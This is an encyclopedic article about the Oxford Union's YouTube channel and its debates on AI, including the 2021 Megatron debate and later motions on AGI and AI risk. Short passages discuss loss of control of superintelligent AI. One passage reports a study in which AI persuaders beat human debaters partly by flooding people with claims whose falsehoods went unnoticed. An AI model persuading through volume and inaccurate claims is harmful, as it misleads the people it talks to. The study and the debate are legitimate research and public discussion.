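# The Oxford Union's YouTube channel and its debates on AI risk

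## How the Oxford Union holds its debates and publishes them on YouTube

The Oxford Union is a student debating society in Oxford, England. On most Thursdays in term it holds a formal debate in which politicians, academics and other public figures speak alongside students. It has had a YouTube channel since 2007. Since 2021, several debates and talks in its chamber have been about artificial intelligence, and some have addressed whether AI is an existential threat, meaning a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The Union ran some of these events itself, while outside bodies used the chamber to run the others.

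### The society and its officers

A group of students started the society in 1823. They met in secret, because the university at that time forbade its junior members to discuss certain subjects, theology among them. The university dropped those restrictions long ago, but the Union has stayed outside it. It is a private members' club, as Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, noted in a report on students' complaints about it, and the university has no jurisdiction over it. (The Student Union, which represents Oxford students in general, is a separate organisation and often a hostile one.)

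Most members buy life membership, which is open to anyone who has enrolled at the University of Oxford. Students at Oxford Brookes, the city's other university, and at a few other institutions can join for the length of their courses. Cherwell's *Student Union to condemn Oxford Union for controversial speakers* reports the Student Council's objection that students must pay up to £350 in dues to challenge a speaker in person. Few student members go to debates regularly.

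A president, a librarian, a treasurer and a secretary, all students, lead the society. Members elect officers near the end of every term, so a president has one term of about eight weeks to put on a programme. The president for Michaelmas 2026 (Oxford's autumn term) is Gareth Lim Yefeng of St Peter's College. The Union publishes its printed programme, called the term card, on Issuu. In that term's card, the secretary remembers watching Union debates online at home in India, years before joining.

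The Union's building belongs to a charity with its own trustees, the Oxford Literary and Debating Union Trust. The Union sold it to the trust in the 1970s, when it was short of money, and now occupies the rooms under a licence. The trust also hires out rooms for a fee, so a university department can hold its own debate in the Union's chamber without it being a Union event.

### A Thursday debate

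The president and committee choose the main motions and invite the guests. A motion is the statement under debate, and it usually begins "This House believes" or "This House would", where "House" means the people in the chamber. The speakers for the motion are called the proposition, and those against it are called the opposition.

Line-ups change, often late. The Massachusetts Review's *Oxford Union President on the Israel-Palestine Debate* is Ebrahim Osman-Mowafy's account of a debate he organised in November 2024. The original proposition included the political scientist Norman Finkelstein, and the original opposition included the historian Benny Morris. Morris dropped out, and neither man spoke on the night. The president who picked the motion sometimes argues one side of it. Osman-Mowafy was one of the four speakers for the motion at his debate, and a later president, Arwa Elrayess,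 also stepped in for a missing student at a 2026 debate on Islam and the West, which the blog Dead Wild Roses (2026) described.

The Oxford Union (2025) set out the order of the evening in its term card for Michaelmas 2025. The speakers first dine together, and members can enter a ballot to join them. An emergency debate with only student speakers starts at 7.45pm, on a topical motion picked that week by a committee open to all members. The main debate starts at 8.30pm.

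The two sides then speak in turn, starting with the proposition. Students tend to speak first, followed by the guests. Cherwell reported that at a debate on cancel culture, two student officers began by making fun of their opponents, in one case for seeking the Union presidency, before the American writer Naomi Wolf spoke. The debates are partly a show, and regulars expect jokes about Union politics that guests and viewers in other countries are unlikely to understand.

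Any member in the audience can interrupt a speaker by raising a hand and calling out "Point of Information". The speaker may refuse or let the member briefly put a disagreement to them. The chair also calls on members to make two-minute floor speeches before the last two main speakers, which lets the final speaker on each side respond to them. The best floor speech wins a prize, which in some weeks is a £100 restaurant voucher.

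The evening ends with the division, in which members vote by leaving through a door marked "Ayes" or a door marked "Noes". *Oxford Union votes to remain in the ECHR* (Garrett, 2026) reports that the House recently rejected a motion that the United Kingdom should withdraw from the European Convention on Human Rights. The vote totals are small. A motion on independence for Kashmir passed by 207 votes to 108 in November 2024, and one on colonial reparations by 185 to 56 in 2015. Even so, the result can make national news, as it did in 1933 when the House voted that it would not fight "for its King and country".

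The Union also hosts individual guests, who give a speech or an interview and then take questions. These events have no motion, opposing speaker or vote, but their videos appear in the same list as the debates on YouTube.

### What the channel publishes

*OxfordUnion YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), from the analytics site vidIQ, dates the channel to 6 September 2007. On 3 June 2025 it had 2.3 million subscribers, about 3,050 videos and 353 million total views. By November 2026 the subscriber count had reached 2.5 million, according to Summify's *Oxford Union*, a page that summarises the channel's videos.

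Those totals work out at roughly 116,000 views per video, but few videos are close to that average. In February 2026, the social media tracker LunarCrush listed "engagements" for many of the channel's videos. Engagements are LunarCrush's own measure and differ from views, so the figures are best for comparing one video with another. The journalist Mehdi Hasan's 2013 speech in defence of Islam had 12.9 million engagements, while many speeches by less famous people, or on less heated motions, had tens of thousands.

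For years the Union has usually cut each debate into one video per speaker. Older titles and descriptions often give the speaker's place in the order, such as "3/8" or "the seventh speech of eight". The titles from a debate on Churchill, posted in February 2026, give the speaker's name, the motion and the side but no number, so viewers have to work out who came before and who replied. Some descriptions warn that the speaker is a competitive debater and may not hold the views in the speech. One speech with this warning, by a student arguing in 2017 that social media corrupts human interactions, had 1.8 million engagements.

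This matters because a debate speaker picks the evidence that helps their side and leaves their opponents to supply the rest. In the chamber the opponents reply within minutes, but on YouTube their reply is in a separate video, which the viewer may never open. Choosing a single speech for its topic is a sensible way to use YouTube, but a poor way to hear a debate. *Climate Realism at Oxford*, a post on a University of Bath blog, is a typical case. It praises a speech by the podcaster Konstantin Kisin in a debate on "woke culture", and explains that the writer was drawn to the speech by its theme, climate change.

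On 18 December 2025 the channel posted two speeches from a debate between India and Pakistan as separate videos. Moosa Harraj, then the Union's president, spoke for the proposition, and Devarchan Banerjee spoke for the opposition. By February, LunarCrush had counted 10,400 engagements for Harraj's video and 47,400 for Banerjee's. If engagements track viewers at all closely, most people who watched Banerjee's video did not watch Harraj's.

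Viewers may have watched the full debate instead. The channel posted it on the same day, and it had 457,000 engagements, several times as many as the two speeches combined. Full debates have since become common, and Summify lists nine from July to the start of September 2026. The one on Islam and the West runs about two hours and thirty-seven minutes, according to Dead Wild Roses, which is long for someone who wants to hear only one speaker.

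Upload dates also don't reliably show when a debate took place. The Union scheduled a debate on the mainstream media for 30 October 2025. It uploaded the full recording ten weeks later, on 8 January 2026, and at least one of the individual speeches nearly two weeks after that.

### How far one speech can travel

Shashi Tharoor, an Indian member of parliament and former United Nations official, spoke at the Union on 28 May 2015 for the motion that Britain owes reparations to its former colonies. He was the seventh speaker and the last for the proposition, and he spoke for about fifteen minutes, although his limit was eight. He argued that Britain had financed its rise by wrecking Indian industry, and that India's share of the world economy had fallen from 23% to under 4% by the time the British left. He cared more about the principle of a debt than the sum, and suggested a token payment of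 one pound a year for two hundred years.

About 240 people voted that night. Within a week of being posted on YouTube, Tharoor's speech was the channel's fifth most-watched video. Indian newspapers and broadcasters covered it, and on 23 July India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, praised it at an event in parliament, although Tharoor belonged to a rival party. Tharoor turned the argument into a book, published in India in 2016 and in Britain the next year as *Inglorious Empire*.

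John MacKenzie, a Scottish historian of empire, spoke directly after Tharoor. He later wrote that many of Tharoor's points were right and others false, since economic power was shifting all over the world in those centuries and Britain was only partly responsible for India's decline. The House sided with Tharoor by more than three to one. Everyone who stayed in the chamber heard MacKenzie speak, but someone who received Tharoor's video from a friend had to look for the reply.

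### Who decides what stays up

Susan Abulhawa, a Palestinian-American novelist, spoke for the motion "This House Believes Israel is an Apartheid State Responsible for Genocide" on 28 November 2024, in the debate that Osman-Mowafy had organised. The Jerusalem Post reported that the motion passed by 278 votes to 59 after an evening of heckling, interruptions and ejections.

The Union posted Abulhawa's speech on 5 December, and it drew hundreds of thousands of views within days. The Union then replaced the video with a shorter version, but accounts differ on when it did so and how much it cut. Middle East Eye's *Oxford Union defies trustees' threat to shut it down over pro-Palestine speech* (2025) reports that the first video stayed up for less than a week and that the Union cut 73 seconds. *This House believes Israel is an apartheid state engaged in genocide* (2026), a statement by the European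 Legal Support Center, which represented Abulhawa, dates the replacement to 13 December and puts the cut at nearly two minutes. The statement lists five missing passages. One alleged that Israeli soldiers had left booby-trapped toys in Lebanon, another concerned the rape of Palestinian detainees, and the others attacked Zionism and Zionists.

The Union seems to have done this because it feared prosecution, though it is less clear for what offence. Abulhawa's lawyers say the Union cited laws against stirring up racial or religious hatred. Cherwell (2025) understood that the Union was worried about counter-terrorism charges. The lawyers also say Abulhawa had accepted the invitation on the written condition that nobody would edit the speech.

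The events that followed are the best evidence of who controls the channel. In June 2025 the standing committee, the elected student body that governs the Union, voted to publish the full speech. Nine of its twenty members resigned to avoid voting, a Union official told Middle East Eye. The trustees had reportedly threatened to shut the Union down if the committee published the speech. An official told TRT World that such an intervention was "a first" (*Oxford Union faces potential closure following Palestinian author's speech*, 2025). Both reports rely on unnamed sources for the threat, so that claim deserves some caution, but the full speech did stay off the channel.

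In October 2025 the members voted to publish the video within 48 hours, but again it did not go online. Harraj, by then president, said in Middle East Eye's *'An assault on history'* that he had voted for publication, but that the Union's staff would not upload the video because legal advice warned them of personal criminal liability. Some officials insisted that he could upload it himself, while another backed his account.

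Abulhawa had meanwhile sued, demanding an apology, damages and the full speech, according to Arab News' *Palestinian-American author sues Oxford Union over censored speech on YouTube* (2025). The speech was restored on 5 October 2026. Two days later her lawyers announced this as a victory, and Middle East Monitor's *Susan Abulhawa wins fight to restore censored Oxford Union speech* (2026) reported it. There is also evidence that does not come from her or her supporters. Summify lists the video under 5 October, and the Oxford Union (2026) posted a statement that day about "a recent dispute resolution", almost certainly this one.

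The students who choose the motions and the guests voted twice to restore one speech to their own channel, but restoring it took a legal claim and nearly 22 months. The restored video appears to be a new upload, and YouTube starts new uploads at zero views, so its counter leaves out the 250,000 or more views that the first version had before the Union removed it.

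## The December 2021 debate with the Megatron language model

In December 2021, a debate in the Union's chamber included speeches by a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next and writes by continuing the text a user gives it. Another organization ran the debate, though several news reports called it an Oxford Union debate.

### A business school's event

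Saïd Business School, part of the University of Oxford, held the debate for students on its postgraduate Diploma in AI for Business, with Professor Michael Smets in the chair. It was not one of the Union's Thursday debates. The school, the organisers and the BBC did not report a vote, so there is no result to cite, though an unreported vote may have taken place. No recording appears to be public on the Union's YouTube channel or the school's.

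The course's two directors, Alex Connock and Andrew Stephen, organised the debate. They described the day in an article for The Conversation, where academics write for the public, and other outlets republished it under various titles. *Will AI ever be ethical?* (Connock and Stephen, 2021) explained that the diploma was in its first year and had already included sessions on automated share trading in Singapore and facial recognition in American policing. The debate ended the course. Jane Wakefield's BBC report, *AI argues for and against itself in Oxford Union debate*, credited the students with devising the project.

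The main motion was "This house believes that AI will never be ethical". The organisers added the model to the speakers for the proposition, then had it write another speech for the opposition. They also used it in other debates on AI they held at the Union that day. Silicon UK, a technology news site, reported that the model contributed written arguments, which someone read out. Nothing suggests that the model received the students' speeches or replied to them.

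The organisers, the school, the BBC and Silicon UK all quoted the model but no students. Even the model's speeches survive only as excerpts of a few sentences each, some with cuts in the middle.

### What the model wrote

The speech for the motion began with the claim that AI is a tool, which people use for good and bad. The next claim was that there are good and bad humans, but no such thing as a good AI. The speech ended with the line that most of the press reported, that countries can escape an arms race over AI only if there is "no AI at all". The argument is incomplete, because the excerpts don't show why nobody should have AI if it is only a tool and the trouble lies with people.

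They don't mention human extinction either, or any harm to humanity as a whole. Connock and Stephen added that idea when they said the model wanted to remove itself from the future because "this was the only way of protecting humanity". The school went further and wrote of AI's "potentially devastating consequences". The speech's reputation as a warning about existential risk therefore rests largely on how the organisers introduced it.

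Connock and Stephen also inserted "[the AIs]" after "We" in the model's sentence "We are not smart enough to make AI ethical", which makes "we" refer to AIs. Wakefield took "we" to mean humans. Hers is the more natural reading, because the previous sentence is about good and bad humans and because people wrote nearly all the text from which the model learned to use the word "we".

The speech against the motion began "AI will be ethical". It contained a prediction that people would use AI to create something "better than the best human beings", and the claim "I've seen it first hand". The excerpt gives no reason to think that "better" means more ethical.

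Megatron also generated a prediction that the best AI would be a "conscious AI" implanted in human brains. It isn't clear which side this was for, because Connock and Stephen quoted it straight after the speech for the motion, while Wakefield presented it as part of the case against.

The excerpts on another motion, "Leaders without technical expertise are a danger to their organisation", suggest that the model did not argue both sides, though the organisers were satisfied that it had. Each passage would fit at least as well on the opposite side. In favour of the motion, the model wrote that busy executives should give up some control and hand their AI work to outside experts, which sounds like a reason not to worry about leaders who lack expertise. Against the motion, it wrote that a company whose leader has no vision for AI is unprepared for the next wave of technology, which seems to support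 the claim that such leaders are a danger.

The organisers admitted one failure. Arguing for the motion "Data will become the most fought-over resource of the 21st century", the model wrote that providing information, rather than goods and services, would define the century's economy. Asked to argue against it, the model wrote that "we" would be able to see everything about a person and store it for unimaginable uses. This only makes data sound more valuable. Connock and Stephen wrote that the model "simply couldn't, or wouldn't" make the opposing case, and Silicon UK called the answer nebulous. Wakefield quoted the two passages one after the other as warnings about data, without telling readers that one was meant as a rebuttal.

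The word "wouldn't" suggests that the model refused, but there is little evidence of that. The model also strayed from the side it was arguing on the leadership motion, and nobody took that as a sign of conviction.

### Which Megatron it was

The school called the model "Megatron 11B" and credited the chip maker Nvidia. Wakefield's report has "Megatron LLB", which looks like the same name with the two ones misread as letters. An article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Reddit-trained artificial intelligence warns researchers about… itself* instead named Megatron-Turing, a much larger system.

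There were in fact several Megatrons by the end of 2021. Alan D. Thompson (2021), who catalogues language models, lists three, which differ in size, in maker and in training text. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages |
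| Megatron-11b | Facebook AI Research | April 2020 | 11 billion | The same as for RoBERTa, an earlier Facebook model |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | October 2021 | 530 billion | The Pile, a large public collection of text, and other sources |

Only Facebook's model matches the name "11B". Its documentation, which is also on the Chinese code-hosting site OpenI, describes 11 billion parameters and a design based on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Nvidia developed a way to split each layer of a model across several processors, so that researchers could train models too big for one. Facebook's researchers used that method to train their own model. Crediting Nvidia with the model is therefore wrong, though the mistake is easy to make because the model is named after Nvidia's method.

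The training data also point to Facebook's Megatron-11b. Connock and Stephen listed the whole of English Wikipedia, 63 million English news articles from 2016 to 2019 and 38 gigabytes of "Reddit discourse". *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figures for the text that Facebook later reused for Megatron-11b: 63 million news articles, collected between September 2016 and February 2019, and a 38-gigabyte collection connected with Reddit. The organisers never published the details of their set-up, but the model was almost certainly Megatron-11b, because the name and the figures are very unlikely to both match by accident.

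According to the paper, the 38 gigabytes were the text of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, not Reddit conversations. The collection would include a news story or blog post shared on Reddit, but not the comments beneath it. Several accounts of the debate got this wrong. Connock and Stephen joked that the Reddit material "must be a pretty depressing read", Wakefield described "public Reddit posts and comments", and IFLScience wrote of "Reddit conversations". IFLScience also named the Pile, which was used to train Megatron-Turing instead.

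These pages made up less than a quarter of the about 160 gigabytes of training text, and news made up nearly half. The rest was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that read like stories. All of it dates from 2019 or earlier, so the model had no training data from the two years before the debate.

### Did it form its own views?

Connock and Stephen wrote of the model that "after such extensive research, it forms its own views". The school said it "is programmed to" do so. Whether the model forms its own views depends on how a model like this produces a speech.

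Megatron-11b divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so a short speech takes a few hundred rounds. The model never looks anything up. Nvidia's researchers listed "article completion" among the uses of such models on the page for *MegatronLM*, which fairly describes the task here.

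*Megatron 11B*, a PyPI page for programmers who want to run the model, gives an example in which the user supplies "Kevin is" and the model returns "Kevin is a great guy." The output is a likely continuation of an English sentence with that opening, not a view the model has formed of a real person.

The two speeches on ethics look like the same process at greater length. Each begins by restating the side the organisers assigned, then continues in the style of people who write in support of that side. "I've seen it first hand" is a phrase technology enthusiasts use, but it can't be true of a program that had seen nothing. The advice to outsource AI work reads like a consultancy's website. The organisers didn't publish their prompts, so nobody can check how much of each speech's direction came from their wording.

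Chance also affected what the model wrote. In the documentation's test on Wikipedia articles, the model was about as uncertain of each next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten or eleven words. Even small differences early in a text can change the rest of it. The next year, when the same course held another debate with AI-written speeches, Saïd Business School quoted Connock as saying that such a system is "merely statistically exploring training datasets" and gives a different answer each time it gets the same prompt. That is very hard to reconcile with the phrase "forms its own views". Because the answers vary, a second attempt at the data motion might have produced a good rebuttal.

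The model argued both sides, but this does not prove that it had no opinion, because students who have opinions do the same every week in competitive debating. Connock and Stephen compared the model to Boris Johnson, a former president of the Union, who wrote one article for Brexit and one against it before he chose a side. To find out whether a model leans one way, a researcher has to ask for its opinion before assigning it a side and check whether the answer is stable. The organisers reported no such test.

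*AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a 2025 paper, measured newer models' prior beliefs and then had the models debate. They were more persuasive when they argued for the side that matched those beliefs, although judges who compared arguments in pairs tended to rate arguments for the other side as higher in quality. So a language model can have a measurable leaning that affects how well it argues. Nobody has shown that Megatron-11b had such a leaning about the ethics of AI, and two speeches written on request could not show it.

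Connock called the invitation a "fascinating but completely relevant gimmick". He argued that AI would be a "morally agnostic" participant in debates for decades to come, as well as their subject. He was right that AI would participate, but a morally agnostic speaker has no views of its own, so his defence of the event contradicts the claim that made it famous.

### From two speeches to one headline

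The organisers' article included both speeches, and some early reports also covered both. On 11 December The Express Tribune's *AI debates own ethics at Oxford Union* (2021) opened by reporting that the model had presented arguments and counter-arguments. The Next Web's *We invited an AI to debate its own ethics* (2021) reprinted the organisers' article a day later under its original title, which took no side but called what the AI said "startling". The BBC's headline also gave both sides.

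Other coverage led with only one side of the debate. Brit Dawson (2021) reported in the headline of *An AI trained on Reddit has warned researchers*, published in the magazine Dazed on 13 December, that the AI would "never be ethical". The World Economic Forum reprinted the organisers' article as "Will AI ever be ethical? Not according to itself". The summary at the top left out the opposing speech, which appeared further down. The report on the school's own website similarly opens with the statement that Megatron "says cancel AI to protect humanity".

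The organisers had asked the model to write in favour of the motion, but Dawson wrote that it appeared to agree with the motion, and the article on the Lifeboat Foundation's site says almost the same. Both treated the speech as the model's answer to a question. The word "warned" is misleading for the same reason, because speakers give warnings of their own accord. A headline about an AI that wrote "AI will be ethical" on request would have been just as accurate.

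By the time the school published its report, the story had appeared in Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish, and in outlets from Australia to Sri Lanka. The Union usually posts each speech as a separate video, which can separate an argument from its reply, but here the reply was overlooked even though it appeared a few paragraphs down in the same article.

### A system built for debate

Two years earlier, on 21 November 2019, the Cambridge Union, a separate society at the University of Cambridge, debated the motion "This House believes AI will bring more harm than good" with Project Debater, a very different system that IBM had designed for arguing. The event was the society's own, and its term card, Cambridge Union's *Michaelmas Term 2019* (2019), lists it as run in association with IBM Research.

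According to Fortune (2019), the system extracted arguments from text or audio, sorted them into categories, summarised them, and delivered the result in a synthetic voice. At Cambridge it opened the case for each side with arguments that members of the public had submitted, and human debaters on both teams then continued. Earlier that year in San Francisco, it had drawn on 400 million published articles to debate alone against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience judged Natarajan the winner.

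Project Debater also produced arguments for both sides, but a separate step sorted them, so it could keep points for the motion out of the case against it. Megatron-11b had only its prompt to keep it on its side, which probably explains why its speeches on leadership and data wandered. It also means that nobody can trace a sentence in its speeches to a person who made the argument, as IBM's designers could hope to do with the arguments people submitted to Project Debater.

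### How persuasive language models have become

Nobody measured whether Megatron's speeches changed anyone's mind, but there is now good evidence about how persuasive far stronger models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

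The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, 43 of the debaters competed again and lost again, by 4.1 points.

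The AI's lead over the coached debaters seems to come from how much it wrote. The debaters typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were very poor at noticing which claims were false.

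The effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

These were typed conversations between strangers, so the results don't transfer directly to a speech before a full chamber. If anything, an AI should do worse in the chamber, because a person reading out its speech talks at human speed and has a time limit. Those conditions are close to the ones in which the AI did only as well as the debaters.

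## Later debates and talks on AI in the Union's chamber

The Union was the venue for a forum on artificial intelligence in June 2014, well before the Megatron debate. One panellist came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to human survival. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Panellist* (2015), a one-line notice posted eighteen months later, gives neither the panellist's name nor the organiser's. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the institute, published *Superintelligence* the month after the forum. The book argues that people might be unable to stop a machine that is far more capable than they are and has different goals. Someone on the panel probably raised this worry, which is usually called loss of control.

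### Shakespeare, Austen, Wilde and Churchill in 2022

Saïd Business School held another debate for its AI diploma in the chamber about six months after the Megatron debate. The motion was "This house believes most of the world's content will soon be created by AI", and a language model wrote speeches in the styles of William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Oscar Wilde and Winston Churchill. The school did not date its report, but mentioned that Google had just suspended an engineer for claiming that the company's AI was sentient, which places the report in June 2022.

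The imitation Shakespeare argued both sides. Against the motion, it wrote that machines learn "only what we bid them learn, no more", and so will never equal human art. For the motion, it wrote that machines would do people's assigned work, leaving them free to do what they love. The second speech is about who has to do dull jobs, so it doesn't answer the first speech's argument about how good machine writing can be.

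The AI imitation of Jane Austen, speaking as Mrs Bennet from *Pride and Prejudice*, welcomed AI as a way to help her daughters find good husbands. The school attributed this to gender stereotypes that the model had picked up from the novel, presumably without anyone instructing it to.

The imitation Churchill came closest to warning about AI risk. It called AI "a very real and present danger to our way of life" and urged people to oppose it before it was too late. But the dangers it listed were to jobs, privacy and "our very humanity", which sounds more like human character than human survival. Wilde's Lady Bracknell thought the motion obviously true and said nothing could be done about it.

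Connock, who also organised this debate, was more careful than he had been about Megatron. He denied that the AI was "being creative" and called it a toddler, "though growing up fast". He also said that in scores of conversations with the organisers, nobody at the major AI companies had said they thought their systems were sentient. The school did not publish a vote.

### A talk at Oxford and a debate at Cambridge in 2023

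The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, spoke at the Union in January 2023. He spoke mainly about the slowing of technological progress and partly about people who fear AI, though British newspapers mostly reported his remarks about the National Health Service. He criticised a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government as protection against catastrophic inventions. He also cited an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who had suggested that humanity should at least try to die with dignity. Thiel treated both as signs that people in technology had lost their nerve.

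This is a real objection to some proposals for preventing extinction, since a government powerful enough to stop every dangerous project would itself be dangerous. Bostrom's paper partly answers it by arguing for such measures only if some invention would let a small group destroy civilisation, and by discussing the measures' risks. Because this was a talk rather than a debate, nobody was there to argue that side at length.

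In October 2023 the Cambridge Union debated whether AI is an existential threat. The speakers included Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded the company Aligned AI. This debate is easily misattributed to the Oxford Union because the two societies have similar names, formats and YouTube channels.

The Oxford Union does not seem to have debated that motion. Its eight main motions for Hilary (the spring term) 2025 covered other subjects, such as multiculturalism, Taiwan and the death of God. Outside the main programme, the Oxford Union (2025) announced an "AI Head to Head" for that term on whether AI was revolutionising the internet or destroying it. The speakers were to be Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics, and a co-founder of Story, a blockchain company whose Story Protocol was sponsoring the event. The announcement focused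 on misinformation and deepfakes and gave no date, and it isn't clear whether the event took place.

### The freshers' debate on ChatGPT

The Union held a debate for first-year students on 25 October 2025 on the motion "This House Believes ChatGPT is Better Than Your Tutor". The university had recently announced free access to ChatGPT for all its students. Vincent Chang, one of the student speakers, reported on the debate for The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, and told readers that he had taken part.

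Three freshers spoke for the motion: Natalie Curtis, Chang and Mia Tipp. The opposing speakers were Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley; Matthew Williams, who teaches politics at Jesus College, Oxford; and Kaelyn Grace Apple, who makes videos about university life. The Oxford Union's term card had reversed the sides, listing Goldberg and Williams as arguing that ChatGPT was better than tutors. Two captions in Chang's article also give the wrong side, but the speeches make clear who argued for each.

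Curtis, a business student who spoke of her own experience of teaching, opened by calling ChatGPT a tool that supplements an Oxford education and does not replace people. This was a strange opening, because ChatGPT can supplement tutors without being better than them. Goldberg, on the other side, took much the same position. He said that Oxford tutors already combine artificial intelligence with "intelligence augmentation", meaning technology that helps people think.

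Chang argued that Oxford rewards students for how clever they appear, above all in final exams, and that AI excels at imitating cleverness. Goldberg answered with a story about Einstein and his chauffeur. In the usual version, the chauffeur has heard Einstein's lecture so often that he can deliver it himself, but he can't answer a question from the audience. Goldberg argued that ChatGPT can likewise produce fluent text without understanding it.

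That reply doesn't fully answer Chang's argument, because if exams reward performance, a student may not care whether the teacher understands anything. Williams did better when he said that a tutorial teaches students "how to survive being wrong". An exam may not test that, but learning it is a good reason to have a tutor. His point also shows that Chang's complaint was mostly about exams.

Tipp probably made the strongest case for the motion. She used a dictionary definition of "better" as "more desirable", and argued that a shy fresher might well prefer a chatbot, which doesn't judge and lets students take as long as they like without using up anyone's time. Williams's line works as a reply here too, since a student who is only ever wrong in front of a machine gets no practice at being wrong in front of people. But this only shows that tutorials are good for shy students, and Tipp had defined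 the motion in terms of what they want.

Closing for the opposition, Apple argued that AI models need new human writing to learn from, but people who rely on the models produce fewer new ideas, so both end up worse off in the long run. She feared that schools would turn out "compliant workers" instead of innovators. Chang reported no reply to this.

The motion lost by 17 votes to 52. In Chang's account, nobody raised the possibility that AI could escape human control.

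Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was due to speak at the Union five days later. The term card promoted her as a business leader committed to "ethical tech" and did not mention AI risk. It isn't clear whether she came.

### The motion on artificial general intelligence

The Union came closest to a debate on extinction or loss of control in the spring of 2026. The Oxford Blue's *Oxford Union termcard released for Hilary Term 2026* (2026) listed the fifth-week motion as "This House Believes that Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Humanity's Last Great Invention". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. If the Union kept to its usual Thursday, the debate was on 19 February.

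The motion echoes a 1965 argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, soon leaving human abilities far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

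Optimists and pessimists could both vote for the motion, which raises the question of extinction without requiring anyone to answer it. An optimist would expect people to stop inventing because machines do it for them, while a pessimist would doubt that the machine will be docile and expect people to stop because they are dead or no longer in charge.

The best reason to vote against the motion is that AGI, as usually defined, is weaker than Good's machine. A system that only matches human researchers would not immediately make them useless, and inventions also need experiments, factories and money. The usual reply is that software is easy to copy. A company with one AI as good as a human researcher could run many thousands of copies, which together might soon build something much closer to what Good had in mind. The speedup would depend largely on how much of the work has to wait for physical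 experiments.

It isn't clear whether the debate went ahead, who spoke, whether the speakers made any of these arguments, or how the House voted.

The same term's programme included a visit by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had been the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. That role made him an obvious person to ask about AI risk, but The Oxford Blue announced him only as a business figure.

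### AI as "the Great Equalizer"

On 25 June 2026 the chamber hosted the public debate of the Connected Life Summit, a student-led conference supported by the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the university. This was not a Union debate. The advance programme, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Connected Life 2026* (2026), offered up to 200 places at £20 each and advertised a debate on "the future of global AI governance". The eventual motion, "This House Believes that AI is the Great Equalizer", was narrower.

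The programme listed two speakers for the motion: Vilas Dhar, who heads a philanthropic foundation, and Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the Oxford Martin School. It listed three against: Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind; Rachel Adams, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; and Rachel Coldicutt, who directs the research company Careful Industries. Coldicutt probably didn't speak, because the Oxford Internet Institute's page for the recording lists Huw Roberts, a doctoral researcher at the institute, in her place. The page also adds Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, to the proposition.

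JA Institute's *Questioning the Role of AI for Human Capital Development* (2026) confirms those changes and outlines the arguments without attributing them to individual speakers. JA is an education charity for young people, and its research director, Howard Leong, chaired the debate. The report also counts Dhar as a member of the "wider JA community", so it is not a neutral account.

The case for the motion was that AI can give a young person help that usually requires money or connections. Someone without a tutor, a specialist teacher or a professional network could get at least part of what each provides. The opposing case was that AI arrives in a world that is already unequal. People with fast internet, a widely used language and good digital skills gain more from AI, and a few companies and countries decide how it works.

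The opposition had the easier job, because AI can help the poor without making people more equal. If a student with no tutor gains a little from AI and a student at an expensive school gains a lot, both are better off but the gap between them has grown. To win, the proposition needed to show that people with less would gain more. JA concluded that the outcome depends less on the technology than on the choices of governments, companies, schools and others. That is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a motion that AI *is* the great equaliser. Neither JA nor the Oxford Internet Institute reports a vote.

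Barez might have been expected to bring up the safety of advanced AI, but JA's report mentions neither extinction nor loss of control.

### Jack Clark and the end of 2026

In the Michaelmas 2026 term card, the Union's librarian, Harry Aldridge, named Jack Clark among the speakers to look forward to that autumn, along with the rapper Tinie Tempah and the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd. Clark co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. By early December there was no sign of a report or recording of him speaking at the Union.

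Clark had already given a lecture in Oxford that year, but at a university event. The university's Human-Centered AI Lab ran the lecture series with the Institute for Ethics in AI and a partner organisation, according to the institute's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* dates the lecture to 20 May. Clark said many people were in denial about AI's progress, and compared the lack of preparation to the failure to prepare for pandemics such as COVID-19.

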